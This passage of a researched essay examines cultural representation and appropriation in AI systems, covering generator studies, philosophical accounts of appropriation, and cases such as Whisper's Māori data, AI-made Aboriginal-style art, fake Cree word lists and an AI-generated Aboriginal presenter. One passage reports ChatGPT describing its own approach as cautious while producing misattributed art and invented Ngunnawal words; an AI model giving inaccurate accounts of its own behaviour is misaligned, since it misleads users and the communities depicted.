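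The researchers then looked for the part of the text encoder that carried this information. When the prompt named the culture, two model judges picked the correct culture out of 15 for 35.6 percent of the pictures from PEA-Diffusion, one of the models. Switching off a few units in a single layer of the encoder cut that figure to 7.7 percent, close to chance, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 33.0 percent.

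The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both tested AltDiffusion, which was built for several languages and was the only model with a positive average in the study by Holtermann and colleagues. If an encoder captures the meaning of the words well, its output may depend less on the language they are in, even when the language would be a useful cue. Whether the language should affect the image also depends on the request. A Turkish speaker who asks for a traditional building may well want a Turkish one, but a Finnish speaker who asks for a German person has already specified the nationality.

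Some commercial systems may avoid the language effect by translating requests into English first. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language. Prompt revision can therefore remove one source of stereotypes while adding others.

Newer systems do seem to respond little to language, at least in the values that their pictures convey. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, gave six systems 960 scenarios that leave a value open, such as a family setting the rules for their home. Other models judged whether each picture suggested, for example, hierarchy or equality. For each value, the researchers calculated a score from −1 to 1:

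score = (pictures showing only A − pictures showing only B) ÷ pictures showing A, B or both

If 20 pictures suggested only hierarchy, 70 only equality and 10 both, the hierarchy score would be (20 − 70) ÷ 100, or −0.5.

Switching prompts from English to Chinese changed each value's score by at most 0.09 on average. Naming a country had a larger effect. In English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 and lowered the individualism score by 0.22. Most systems still stayed on the same side of each scale, leaning towards equality, individualism and enjoyment, much as language models lean towards self-expressive values.

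These results do not contradict the earlier ones about language, because Lyu and colleagues measured something different. A picture of a family making decisions as equals could still show a snowy forest outside the window. Their automatic judgments are also only moderately reliable. On a sample of 60 pictures, agreement with human reviewers was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### Correcting pictures with cultural vectors

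Revised prompts are plain text, so developers could look for stereotypes there and remove them, although nobody has yet shown how much this would help. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, changed the image model instead. They gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 extra training on pictures of one country and recorded how each of the model's weights changed. The list of changes is the country's cultural vector, *τ*:

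*τ* = weights after the extra training − original weights

new weights = original weights + *ατ*

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, that weight's entry in the vector is 0.10. With *α* at 0.7, the new weight is 0.57. Unlike a steering vector, a cultural vector changes the model's weights.

For one test set, CULTIVate, the researchers made vectors for 16 countries from 100 pictures each. The set covers social activities such as weddings, greetings and meals. GPT-4o then graded the new pictures from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the country, how exaggerated they were, and how many wrong elements they contained. The overall score combines the three grades:

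faithfulness = (match + (6 − exaggeration) + (6 − wrong elements)) ÷ 3

With the vectors, the average grades were 4.56, 2.00 and 1.18, so faithfulness was (4.56 + 4.00 + 4.82) ÷ 3 = 4.46. The table compares this with the original model and gives results for two other tests. CulturalFrames, the second test set, covers family life, religion and important dates.

| Test | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Exaggeration before | Exaggeration after |
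|---|---|---|---|---|
| CULTIVate | 3.75 | 4.46 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| CulturalFrames | 4.26 | 4.39 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| CULTIVate activities left out of the training | 3.69 | 3.82 | 2.35 | 2.44 |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary use, because people will ask for things that the training pictures did not include. In that row, faithfulness rose by only 0.13, and the pictures became slightly more exaggerated. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is also an old model, so a better generator might gain less.

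The scores in the table depend on GPT-4o's judgment. People from ten countries preferred vectors made from generated pictures to vectors made from real photographs in 62 percent of comparisons, but they did not compare either kind with the original model. In a separate study, people compared the original model with a method that blends the vectors of similar countries when a country has no training pictures. The blended version had the best average rank in 10 of 11 countries, although GPT-4o's faithfulness score rose only from 3.75 to 3.82.

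A vector can also make images worse. With *α* at 2, faithfulness on CULTIVate fell to 1.59, and exaggeration rose to 4.61 out of 5. In a smaller test, the vector for Iran raised the score for pictures of Iran from 3.31 to 3.89 but lowered the score for pictures of the United States from 3.92 to 2.48. A system that used such vectors would have to identify which country a picture was about before choosing one, and it could misidentify the country.

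Another risk comes from the training images, which for CULTIVate were made by three commercial generators, including DALL-E 3. The vectors may therefore encode clichés that prompt revision added. Malakouti and colleagues warn that strengthening a vector may amplify stereotypes or add cultural elements that do not belong. They also caution that a better faithfulness score does not mean that the bias is gone or that the images accurately represent every community in a country.

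## When reusing a culture's material is appropriation

A cultural group may object even to accurate copies of its designs, and philosophers have tried to work out when such objections are justified. Philosophers mostly use "appropriation" neutrally, to mean any use of a culture's material by outsiders, but "borrowing" is a clearer word for this.

### Young on harm and offence

Young (2008), in *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, defends most borrowing by artists and distinguishes three kinds.

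| Kind | What outsiders take or use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A physical work | Lord Elgin took the Parthenon friezes to Britain |
| Content | A story, style or motif | Picasso used motifs from African carvings |
| Subject | The lives of people in the culture | Tony Hillerman wrote novels about Native Americans |

Image generators borrow content and subjects. Young doubts that borrowing a subject takes anything away from the culture depicted. According to *What does "appropriation" mean?*, a set of excerpts from Young's book, his reason is that artists who depict another culture depict their own experience of it, and its members still have theirs. The depiction can still misrepresent or offend people.

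Young follows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in separating harm from offence. Harm sets back people's interests or violates their rights. Profound offence strikes at their moral sensibilities or their sense of who they are, and they can feel it at the mere idea of something. Put together from the book and from a review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

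1. Borrowing is wrong if it steals from members of a culture, harms them in some other way, or profoundly offends them without a good enough reason.
2. Most artistic borrowing neither steals nor harms, because styles and subjects belong to an artistic commons that no culture may monopolise.
3. When borrowing does cause profound offence, its value as inquiry or as the artist's self-realisation usually outweighs the offence.
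4. Most artistic borrowing is therefore not wrong.

The third premise has limits. Nguyen and Strohl (2019) report in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* that Young thinks profound offence is decisive if members of the culture widely agree about it and no competing consideration outweighs it. One example is a mural in British Columbia's parliament buildings that shows a bare-breasted Indigenous woman helping to build a colonial fort.

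The second premise is easier to attack. Young accepts that Hollywood Westerns harmed Native Americans but finds it hard to say how much, and adds that the same films would have been just as wrong if insiders had made them.

### Matthes on credibility and oppression

Matthes (2016), in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?*, replies that Young overlooks how the harm comes about. Matthes explains it using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of a credibility deficit, which a speaker suffers when prejudice makes listeners believe her less than they should.

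1. Prejudice gives members of marginalised groups too little credibility and members of dominant groups too much.
2. When outsiders from a dominant group depict a marginalised one, stereotypes feed the prejudice, and even accurate depictions can make the outsiders look like the experts.
3. People suffer harm when others do not treat them as knowledgeable about their own lives.
4. Borrowing can therefore harm a marginalised group even when the depiction is accurate.

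If this argument is right, making an image generator more accurate will not remove the harm. But Matthes supports the second premise, a claim about audiences, with philosophical work and the testimony of Indigenous writers, not with measurements of what audiences come to believe.

Matthes (2018), in *Cultural Appropriation and Oppression*, extends the argument beyond credibility:

1. People object to borrowing on several grounds, including that it silences, exploits, misrepresents or offends.
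2. These objections seem sound when the group is oppressed. They seem weak when an oppressed group borrows from a dominant one, or when neither group is oppressed.
3. The best explanation is that borrowing is wrong because it expresses or worsens oppression.
4. Where there is no oppression, borrowing is not wrong as appropriation, and where there is, the group's permission can make it acceptable.

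Any complaint about outsiders requires a test of who belongs to the culture. Matthes warns that such a test may rely on cultural essentialism, the assumption that a culture has fixed features which all its real members share. A test based on this assumption excludes people who do not fit and reduces their credibility, much as appropriation does. Adrienne Keene, a scholar of Native American ancestry who writes about appropriation, has had her own membership questioned because of her skin colour and upbringing.

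Letting people decide for themselves whether they belong to a culture would avoid this, but then nobody who sincerely claimed membership could be an appropriator, and some of the most criticised borrowers do claim it. Matthes proposes spending less effort on identifying individual appropriators and more on the inequality that makes their borrowing harmful. Matthes concedes that this does not work for secret practices, because the harm there depends on who counts as an outsider.

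### Nguyen and Strohl on intimacy

People often ask outsiders to leave a custom alone without offering any evidence of harm. Nguyen and Strohl think such a request can carry weight by itself. Someone who says "Please don't touch me" does not have to give a reason. Someone who says that touch gives her hives has given one, and her claim fails if it is false. Many requests about culture are of the first type, and the argument for respecting them starts from couples:

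1. A couple may decide who can read their love letters, and other people have a reason to respect that decision.
2. Some practices of large groups are intimate in a similar way, because they express or create a sense of belonging that members value.
3. Members of such a group may therefore decide together whether outsiders can use those practices.
4. Outsiders who ignore the decision commit a breach of intimacy, even if they do no other harm.

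Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and oppression strengthens it. If the group welcomes borrowing, there is no breach, and an outsider who condemns the borrowing on the group's behalf oversteps. The account also explains why people protest about hairstyles, music and ceremonies but hardly ever about Chinese farming terraces or European traffic circles, which do little to bind a group together.

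Matthes objects that the Ku Klux Klan has intimate practices too, and that its wishes about them give nobody even a weak reason to comply. Nguyen and Strohl answer that the Klan's vileness outweighs its claim, and offer a fairer test. They imagine a decent group, neither oppressed nor privileged, that has a ceremonial dance. Many members ask outsiders not to perform it, and no member disagrees. Most people would probably feel they had some reason to comply, which the oppression account cannot explain. That reason is small, though, and in disputes about Indigenous art the group is usually oppressed as well, so the two accounts will often lead to the same conclusion.

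Others reject parts of both accounts. *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness* (Dodd, 2021) accepts that groups have intimacy but argues that a group can be wrong about whether an outsider has breached it. *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts* (Young, 2021) argues that neither Matthes nor Nguyen and Strohl have justified their claims.

### The defence of borrowing

Cultures have always mixed. Goethe took motifs from Hafiz, a fourteenth-century Persian poet. *se-Shweshwe Inspired Fashion Generation* (Malobola, Rostamzadeh and Mohamed, 2022) traces shweshwe, a printed cotton that many brides in southern Africa wear, to the flowered Indian cottons that spread through Europe in the sixteenth century. Traders later brought the cloth from Europe to South Africa, where Xhosa, Basotho and Batswana people made it part of their own dress. A South African company now makes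 it and has bought the rights to the most popular brand. A general rule against borrowing would have prevented this tradition.

Defenders of borrowing also argue that nobody owns a style. According to Gutmann (2026), all complaints of appropriation rest on the premise that groups collectively own their culture, or should. Malik (2017), in *Cultural Appropriation and Secular Blasphemy*, argues that nobody owns a culture and that restricting who may use one does nothing for justice. Thierbach-McLean (2025), in *Reconciliation or Segregation?*, credits the idea of appropriation with exposing colonial patterns in seemingly friendly exchanges, but criticises its rigidity.

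The point about ownership does not affect the accounts of Matthes or of Nguyen and Strohl, who all agree that the wrong need not involve property. Carnegy-Arbuthnott, by contrast, defends a limited kind of group ownership based on people's interest in presenting themselves to others on their own terms. A group gains such a claim when oppression sets back that interest, and having invented something is not enough. The mixed origins of shweshwe would therefore not defeat a claim to it, because the claim would rest on what the cloth does for people now.

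Appropriation is harder to judge when members of a group disagree about it. In 2015 the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston let visitors try on kimonos in front of Monet's painting of his wife wearing one. A small, ethnically mixed group of protesters called this appropriation. Japanese counter-protesters defended the event, and Japan's public broadcaster had supplied the kimonos. The museum stopped the try-ons, which in effect let the people with the most restrictive view overrule the others.

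Nguyen and Strohl suggest treating a loosely organised group as having decided when a considerable number of members say the same thing and few disagree. Requiring unanimity would forbid almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether members had to give permission or object. *What is Religious Appropriation and Why Does it Matter?*, a University of Chicago Divinity School essay on borrowed religious practices, looks instead to members marginalised within their own community, such as women and Black practitioners. The two approaches can conflict because the most vulnerable members may be a small minority.

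Together, these arguments make a good case against blanket bans, but a much weaker one against a specific request from an organised people about one design.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a user asks an image generator for a painting in the style of a living Indigenous people and sells 300 prints of it. A data collector copied photographs of paintings from gallery websites, a developer trained the generator on them, and an online shop takes a share of each sale. Painters among the people sell banded landscapes to visitors and disagree about whether outsiders may paint such landscapes too. But the people's elected council has asked outsiders never to reproduce a spiral that belongs to a ceremony, and no member has objected to this request. The user asked only for the style, but the generator added the spiral because it appears in many of the training pictures.

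On Young's account, the landscape style is part of the artistic commons, and the prints are harmful only if they deprive the painters of something, such as sales. But if members widely find the use of the spiral profoundly offensive, Young would weigh that offence against the value of the art. That value is small here, because typing one sentence to get something to sell is a poor example of self-realisation. Young's defence therefore protects these prints much less than it protects a great deal of human art.

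The landscapes could also be objectionable on Matthes's account. If the people are oppressed, the user and the shop are exploiting them in a familiar way, by profiting from their work without asking or paying. Buyers might also learn from the prints what "real" art by this people looks like, and then doubt a painter who works differently. Permission and a fair share of the money could change this assessment. On Carnegy-Arbuthnott's account, the people might even have a claim to own the style if the prints made it harder for them to present themselves on their own terms.

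On Nguyen and Strohl's account, printing the spiral is a breach of intimacy, and the council gives the people a recognised way to say so. The account has no clear answer about the landscapes because the painters have not settled the matter. An outsider who campaigned against the landscape prints on the people's behalf would be deciding it for them.

### Who the appropriator is

The user's identity is not enough to determine whether anyone has appropriated anything, even though the user is the obvious candidate, having chosen the people's name and put the prints on sale. If the user belongs to the people, the user is not an outsider, but the collector and the developer have still taken the paintings and built a product with them.

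The dispute is over whether the photographs were available, and for what uses, so the collector can't settle it by replying, as he or she might, that they were already public. Cattien and Stopford point out in *The appropriating subject* that common definitions of cultural "appreciation" presuppose that the material was already available. A couple who show their love letters to friends have not agreed to publish them. Similarly, painters who let a gallery post photographs may have agreed only to let people look at them.

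Rostamzadeh, Denton and Petrini (2021) raise a similar problem in *Ethics and Creativity in Computer Vision*. They ask how much credit should go to the inventor of an algorithm, how much to the artist who uses it, and how much to the people whose work trained it. They leave the question open and add that traditional designs often have no single creator to credit.

Blame is easier to divide than credit, because several people can each be fully to blame for different things. The collector copied without asking, the developer sold access to the style by name, and the user and the shop made money from the prints. Their responsibility for the spiral depends on what they knew and could have prevented. The user may never have heard of the ceremony. The developer could have consulted the council before offering the style, and only the developer can stop the generator from drawing the spiral for any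 user.

The generator presumably intended nothing, but on most of the accounts this makes no difference. Harm and offence depend on what happens to people, and Matthes cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger's point that structural oppression may have no individual oppressor. *Putting the Appropriator Back in Cultural Appropriation* (2021) is the exception, because it locates the wrong in agents who show disregard for a culture and its members. A company can show such disregard even though a program without attitudes cannot. On this view, the first print with the spiral might be an innocent accident if nobody had been careless. Further prints would show disregard once the council had written to the developer and the shop.

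The generator's lack of intentions also weakens one defence of borrowing. Young defends artists who depict their own experience of another culture and develop themselves by doing so. The generator has no such experience to depict, because it derives its landscapes from other people's pictures.

### What scale changes

Malobola and colleagues were among the first to write about "algorithmic cultural appropriation". They wanted to help small South African sewing businesses show customers a design before making a sample, so they trained a model to turn sketches into pictures of shweshwe dresses. They leave open the question of where the boundary between appropriation and appreciation lies, but argue that the speed and scale at which algorithms produce designs put the people who use them in a position of power, and that automation can make it easier to strip a design of its meaning.

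Their own method shows how hard the problem is. They collected their 500 pictures through an image search that drew on social media and blogs, and removed the faces for privacy, but they do not mention asking the dressmakers for permission. Their project was meant to support a tradition, yet they gathered its material in much the same way as the collector in the invented case.

Scale matters most on Matthes's account, because what the public believes about a people depends on all the pictures it sees. If the painters in the invented case post 500 pictures a year under their people's name and one human imitator posts 50, the painters supply 91 percent of the pictures. If users of the generator post 50,000, the painters' share falls to about 1 percent, even though no single user posts more than the imitator did. Together, these pictures might drown out the people's own work even if each is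 harmless alone.

On the intimacy account, even one forbidden spiral is a breach. Producing them at scale multiplies the breaches and removes occasions for anyone to ask permission or refuse it. The composer Steve Reich, one of Young's examples, studied with a master drummer from Ghana, who could have told him if a rhythm was not for outsiders. Rostamzadeh and colleagues worry that generative tools let people take from marginalised cultures without understanding the material or giving the community any say. The council could have written to one imitator, but it cannot find and write to thousands of users, so its request has to reach the developer.

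## How AI systems collect, imitate and impersonate cultures

In the invented case, everyone knows who copied the photographs, who trained the generator and what the people's council has asked for, but in real disputes people often have to work this out from outside. In some cases, a developer collects a people's recordings, texts or pictures as training data. In others, users generate work that imitates a people's art or language, or a creator generates a person and presents that person as a member of the people. Anyone can check the imitations and impersonators because they appear in public, but collection mostly happens out of sight.

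### Māori speech in Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that 1,381 of these hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language.

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit that runs Māori broadcasts and archives the language, had built its own speech recognition. It responded to Whisper on the site of its language project, Papa Reo. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called a single model for so many languages ground-breaking. They asked why it had attracted so little notice when critics were attacking image generators for appropriating artists' work. Their main questions, quoted by Willison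 (2023), were where the researchers got Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result for anyone to use. That release is hard to undo because OpenAI can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, did not object to the technology itself, and said that such tools can help to revive Indigenous languages. He objected to a non-Māori organisation releasing a model of the Māori language, and to developers scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property. Te Hiku had already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. (The next section covers the licence and models it uses instead.)

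Whisper's mistakes in Māori are well documented, because OpenAI measured them. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that the best version of the model had an error rate of 38.5 percent in Māori and 4.2 percent in English. In a 200-word news item, that is about 77 errors in Māori and 8 in English. Some of the Māori errors may be small, since a missing macron (the bar that marks a long vowel) would count as a wrong word. The smallest version had an error rate of 94.5 percent in Māori. Anyone who published its transcripts unchecked would have added a lot of bad Māori to the web, where the next crawl could collect it, but the scores do not show how often people did this.

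The larger harms are still predictions. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told Chandran that generative tools could teach false Indigenous histories, and that peoples without control of their data would be "re-colonised". Chandran's report gives no example of Whisper teaching false history. Improving Whisper's accuracy would not resolve Te Hiku's questions about permission, and would probably require more Māori recordings.

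### Songs in shared datasets

In June 2026 *The Atlantic*, an American magazine, reported that AI developers were sharing four datasets that covered more than 21 million music recordings, and published a tool for searching them. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, looked up its members. Its *Songs from Midnight Oil, Crowded House, Sia, Lorde, Stan Walker & more* (2026) lists the results, which include the Aboriginal musicians Yothu Yindi and Gurrumul, and Horomona Horo, who plays traditional Māori instruments.

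Dame Hinewehi Mohi, the organisation's director of Māori membership, said that scraping strips the music of its context and disconnects it from its origins. Waatea News' *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* (2026) reports that she regards Māori-language songs as taonga (treasures) that carry language, identity and whakapapa (genealogy). Her colleague Leah Flanagan said that cultural protocols, as well as copyright, govern many of the Aboriginal recordings. She added that some of the material, which she did not identify, had never been available for commercial use on any terms. In Waatea News' *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights*, lawyers similarly say that copyright typically deals with individual works, while communities hold songs and stories collectively across generations.

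A song's appearance in the search results does not prove that it was used to train a model, though APRA AMCOS's statement presents the results as proof of which songs have been "fed into AI training systems". According to OkayAfrica's *Here's Everything Going On in AI and Music Right Now*, three of the four datasets contain no audio, only track descriptions and links to YouTube and Spotify. Before training on a listed song, a developer must download the list and run a program that fetches the audio. Google and Stability AI are the only companies known to have used any of the four datasets. They used the smallest, the Free Music Archive, whose tracks the artists had released under licences that permit sharing.

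Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* attributes the largest dataset to LAION, a German non-profit. LAION says the dataset is for academic research and warns against commercial use. The makers of the second largest took it down after the investigation, citing public controversy and threats to their privacy, and said that nobody had trained a generative model on their data. They could hardly know this, since people had downloaded each dataset several thousand times. The Big Idea's *Thousands of NZ songs used in AI training datasets* (2026) calls a song's presence in a dataset close to proof that someone has used it. Given the number of downloads, somebody probably trained on the large datasets, but that is not evidence that a particular company did so or that a particular song was used.

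The lack of consent is better established. The composer Rhian Sheehan found much of his catalogue in the datasets, although he had switched off the YouTube setting that lets other companies train on his music and had not given his distributors permission.

Most figures for lost income are forecasts by organisations that represent creators. APRA AMCOS expects songwriters in Australia and New Zealand to lose 23 percent of their revenue unless governments make licensing mandatory. A study for CISAC, the global body for authors' societies, put the loss at 24 percent by 2028. The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, alleged in a lawsuit that the music generator Suno had already cut its licensing revenue by nearly 80 percent, but no court has tested that figure yet.

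In April 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44 percent of new uploads. These tracks made up 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged 85 percent of those streams fraudulent. Real listeners to AI-generated music therefore accounted for at most about 0.45 percent of all streams. Musicians who make music for advertisements and videos may face more competition from AI, since a buyer who wants a cheap background track may not care who made it.

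These figures don't separate Indigenous musicians from others. The Wire's *AI risks Indigenous cultural appropriation* reports that 89 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander songwriters fear cultural appropriation through AI. The survey doesn't show how much appropriation has taken place.

### Aboriginal-style art on request

Imitations are easier to examine because people sell them openly. In March 2025, *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) reported that Adobe Stock, a site where contributors sell pictures for commercial use, was offering AI-generated Aboriginal-style paintings and portraits labelled as Indigenous Australians. The people in the portraits had random marks on their skin, and one man wore a headband of Native American design. *The problem with AI generated images* (Okely), written for the Arts Law Centre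 of Australia, explains that real body markings belong to particular language groups and can hold sacred knowledge, and that strict rules govern who may wear which design.

Kylie Hill, a Waanyi and Kalkadoon artist, said the pictures were "taking money away from real artists". Hannah McGlade, a Noongar human rights scholar, called for protests and a boycott if Adobe did not act. Adobe replied that it was "on a journey of reconciliation" and that pictures on the site reflect their contributors' creative vision and "should not be interpreted as factual". It did not explain how it trained its own models or whether it had consulted anyone. ABC News' *Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (2025) reported that hundreds of generated Aboriginal-style pictures were still for sale on the site five months later.

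ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, also tested the generators. It asked ChatGPT for a Dreamtime artwork (one about the ancestral creation stories) on Ngunnawal country, where the federal parliament stands. ChatGPT produced a dot painting of two goannas (large lizards). Jude Barlow, a Ngunnawal elder, said none of her people's art is dot painting.

The journalists then asked for a story to go with the picture. ChatGPT named the goannas Buru and Yarra, which Barlow translated as "kangaroo" and "goodbye". Government policies of taking children from their families damaged the Ngunnawal language, and the community has painstakingly reconstructed its vocabulary. Barlow objected to the mistakes and to the use of the language without consultation, which she called "a form of appropriation".

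ChatGPT had described its approach as cautious, saying it would keep to a "safe zone" of generic dot-painting symbols and avoid sacred or community-specific knowledge. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is not reliable, but if this one is accurate, the precaution contributed to the error. Avoiding a people's own designs reduces the risk of copying one that outsiders are not permitted to use, but replacing them with the best-known Aboriginal style attributes other peoples' art to the Ngunnawal. A generator could avoid both problems by declining to produce the picture or by suggesting Ngunnawal artists.

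Midjourney, the other image generator in the test, gave no warnings. The journalists had ChatGPT write a prompt for a Central Australian dot painting and got the images they wanted. Birrunga, a Wiradyuri artist who owns a gallery in Brisbane, agreed that the results looked like Central Desert works but said they lacked the story a real painting conveys. ABC News found several Etsy sellers who openly used AI for "Aboriginal" pieces, which the site's rules allow. ABC News could not determine how many of the sellers there or on Adobe Stock were Indigenous.

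It is also unclear how much income Aboriginal artists have lost to these pictures. A 2022 report by Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that up to 75 percent of the Indigenous-style art on the market was not by First Nations people. International tourists had spent more than 78 million Australian dollars on such art in 2019–20. Both figures come from before image generators were widely available. They show that fakes already had a large market, which supports the lawyer Terri Janke's fear that AI will "multiply the infringements". To show that it has done so, researchers would need figures for artists' sales before and after the generators arrived.

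False information about the art is better documented. In August 2025, several history pages on Facebook shared a picture of a rock painting about six metres high, supposedly of the creation spirit Wandjina in Western Australia. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, 2025) reports that, according to experts, the picture did not match the region's traditional work and appeared to be AI-generated. People have less reason to suspect a fake on a page that claims to teach history than when they see a cheap print on Etsy.

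Artists elsewhere report similar pressure. Koyah Morgan-Banke belongs to the Toquaht, one of the Nuu-chah-nulth peoples of Canada's Pacific coast, and to the Secwépemc. She is a fashion model, a neuroscience student and an artist who works in formline, a style of the region built from flowing outlines. In June 2026 she told O'Malley (2026), in *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, that AI excited her in science but was "horrifying" in creative work, and that she was competing with computer-generated models for jobs. Her account is first-hand evidence of competition, but it does not quantify her losses.

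### Cree words with the wrong meanings

AI systems can imitate languages too, and a learner may be unable to tell. Arppe (2024), in *AI*, examined a series of supposed word lists, sold on Amazon, for Indigenous and other languages. Arppe, a University of Alberta linguist who works on software for Indigenous languages, checked the entries for Plains Cree, a language of western Canada, against their real meanings.

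| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Real meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |

Five of the first eight verbs were entirely wrong, two were loosely related to the right meaning, and one was roughly right. Three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong. The example sentences contained some real Cree words but did not follow Cree grammar. For example, they used separate pronouns where Cree marks the person on the verb.

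Arppe at first feared that someone had copied the university's own dictionary, but found no sign of direct copying. Asking ChatGPT for common Cree words produced nonsense similar to that in the books. ChatGPT correctly translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in one answer, then as "good" in another. The resemblance makes it likely that a chatbot wrote the books, although Arppe did not find out who had published them or how.

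The books certainly contain errors, whoever made them, and these errors do a different kind of damage from a fake painting. A buyer loses money and may learn false meanings, such as that a beaver is a unit of time. If the language is small, the buyer may also have few speakers nearby to ask. Arppe's check does not show how many copies Amazon sold or whether anyone has learned Cree from them. It covers only the first entries, but the same patterns appeared on the other pages Arppe looked at. Arppe also found similar books for languages with large literatures, such as Sanskrit and Kannada, so their maker was probably not targeting Indigenous languages in particular and could have used one formula for any language.

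### Bush Legend

"Bush Legend" is a set of social media accounts on which a fictional Aboriginal man called Jarren presents facts about Australian animals. Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand, generates both Jarren and the animals with AI. The videos began in December 2025, and by January the accounts had almost 200,000 followers, mostly on Facebook and Instagram, according to *No Mob, No Country*, a report by NITV, Australia's Indigenous television service. Some people probably follow on more than one platform, and some may have followed an earlier channel of Mason's, on which AI-generated Māori presenters read made-up news.

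Many followers appear to have believed that Jarren was real, and one commented that he was "a natural". Reports differ on how openly Mason disclosed the use of AI. In January 2026, Guenzler found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram videos (*Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, 2026). Meta, which owns both platforms, says it may require a label for realistic generated video. NITV, however, found a page description that mentioned AI-generated visuals. Guenzler also confirmed that filters on the pages automatically deleted comments that called the videos AI-generated, which made it harder for viewers to warn one another.

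Mason asked followers to subscribe for $2.99 a month. He did not reply to Guenzler, but he had Jarren answer the critics in a video. Jarren said he was not there "to represent any culture or group", that the channel was "simply about animal stories", and that anyone who disliked it could scroll on.

### The charge of digital blackface

In blackface, white stage performers darkened their faces and played Black people as caricatures for paying audiences. Critics call Bush Legend digital blackface because an outsider uses an AI-generated body to perform as a member of a racial group, and gets the attention and money. Tamika Worrell, a Gamilaroi scholar at Macquarie University, makes this argument in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. She calls it "AI Blakface", using the spelling "Blak" that many Aboriginal people have adopted for themselves.

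Worrell argues that creators assemble such characters from stereotypes and mix several cultures. Jarren often wears ochre and jewellery, but as generated decoration they lack the meaning of the real practices. The character is accountable to no community, and the income goes to the creator. Worrell adds that Jarren lets non-Indigenous viewers enjoy an Indigenous presence, often a more palatable one, without dealing with Indigenous people. In the comments, she found people praising Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people.

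Worrell rightly points out that Mason's defence, that the videos are only about animals, does not explain why the presenter has to be Aboriginal. A generated presenter of any appearance could recite the same facts. A better defence might be that Jarren is likeable, whereas blackface ridiculed its subjects. For people who think mockery is essential to blackface, it may be the wrong word here. But this defence does not answer the complaints about money and accountability, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering descriptions in generated text can also stereotype a group.

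Clear labels would deal with the deception but not the rest of the charge. If Mason had hired an Aboriginal presenter, that person could have asked what the body paint was supposed to mean, refused to wear it, and taken a share of the income. Generating the presenter removes these checks and the shared income, even when every viewer knows the presenter is artificial.

Janke told NITV that Jarren "takes space from real First Nations voices". This displacement is not documented, although the size of his audience is. Without him, some of his viewers might have watched Indigenous rangers, and others no Indigenous presenter at all. Viewing figures for real presenters before and after December 2025 would help settle this. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the science education organisation Deadly Science, raised a separate concern about generated images that resemble people who have died.

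The videos also give false information about wildlife. Guenzler describes one that shows the skeleton of an extinct marsupial, the thylacine, with bones in its ear flaps. Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide, warned that viewers might copy Jarren and approach venomous animals, though none of these reports describes an injury. *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the harm to communities as having already occurred. That assessment is AI-generated and cites the concerns of Indigenous leaders and experts, so it adds no independent evidence.

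*The growing AI appropriation threat* (2026), an episode of the North American radio programme Native America Calling, describes many vaguely Native images and videos with hundreds of thousands of admirers. Critics of Bush Legend knew who was responsible for it, but the creators of these images and videos are often anonymous, so the people depicted can contact only the platform.

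## Legal protection and community control of cultural material

Copyright is the main law against copying art, but it rarely protects traditional cultural expressions when outsiders use AI to generate a people's designs, because its purpose is to let an individual who makes something new profit from it for a limited time.

### One design under copyright

Suppose that in the invented case, a living painter used the ceremonial spiral in a canvas in 2015, with the council's permission. A gallery posted a photograph of the canvas, and the collector copied the photograph for the generator's training data. The table shows how the usual tests apply to the spiral and to the canvas, though details differ between countries.

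| Test | The spiral | The 2015 canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have an identifiable author? | No, generations of people handed it down | Yes, the painter |
| Is it original? | No, everyone alive learned it from someone else | Only in what the painter added, such as the composition |
| Is the term still running? | No. Even if one person invented it and died in 1850, a term of life plus 70 years would have ended in 1920 | Yes, until 70 years after the painter's death |
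| Does the generated print infringe? | No, there is no copyright to infringe | Only if it reproduces a substantial part of what the painter added |
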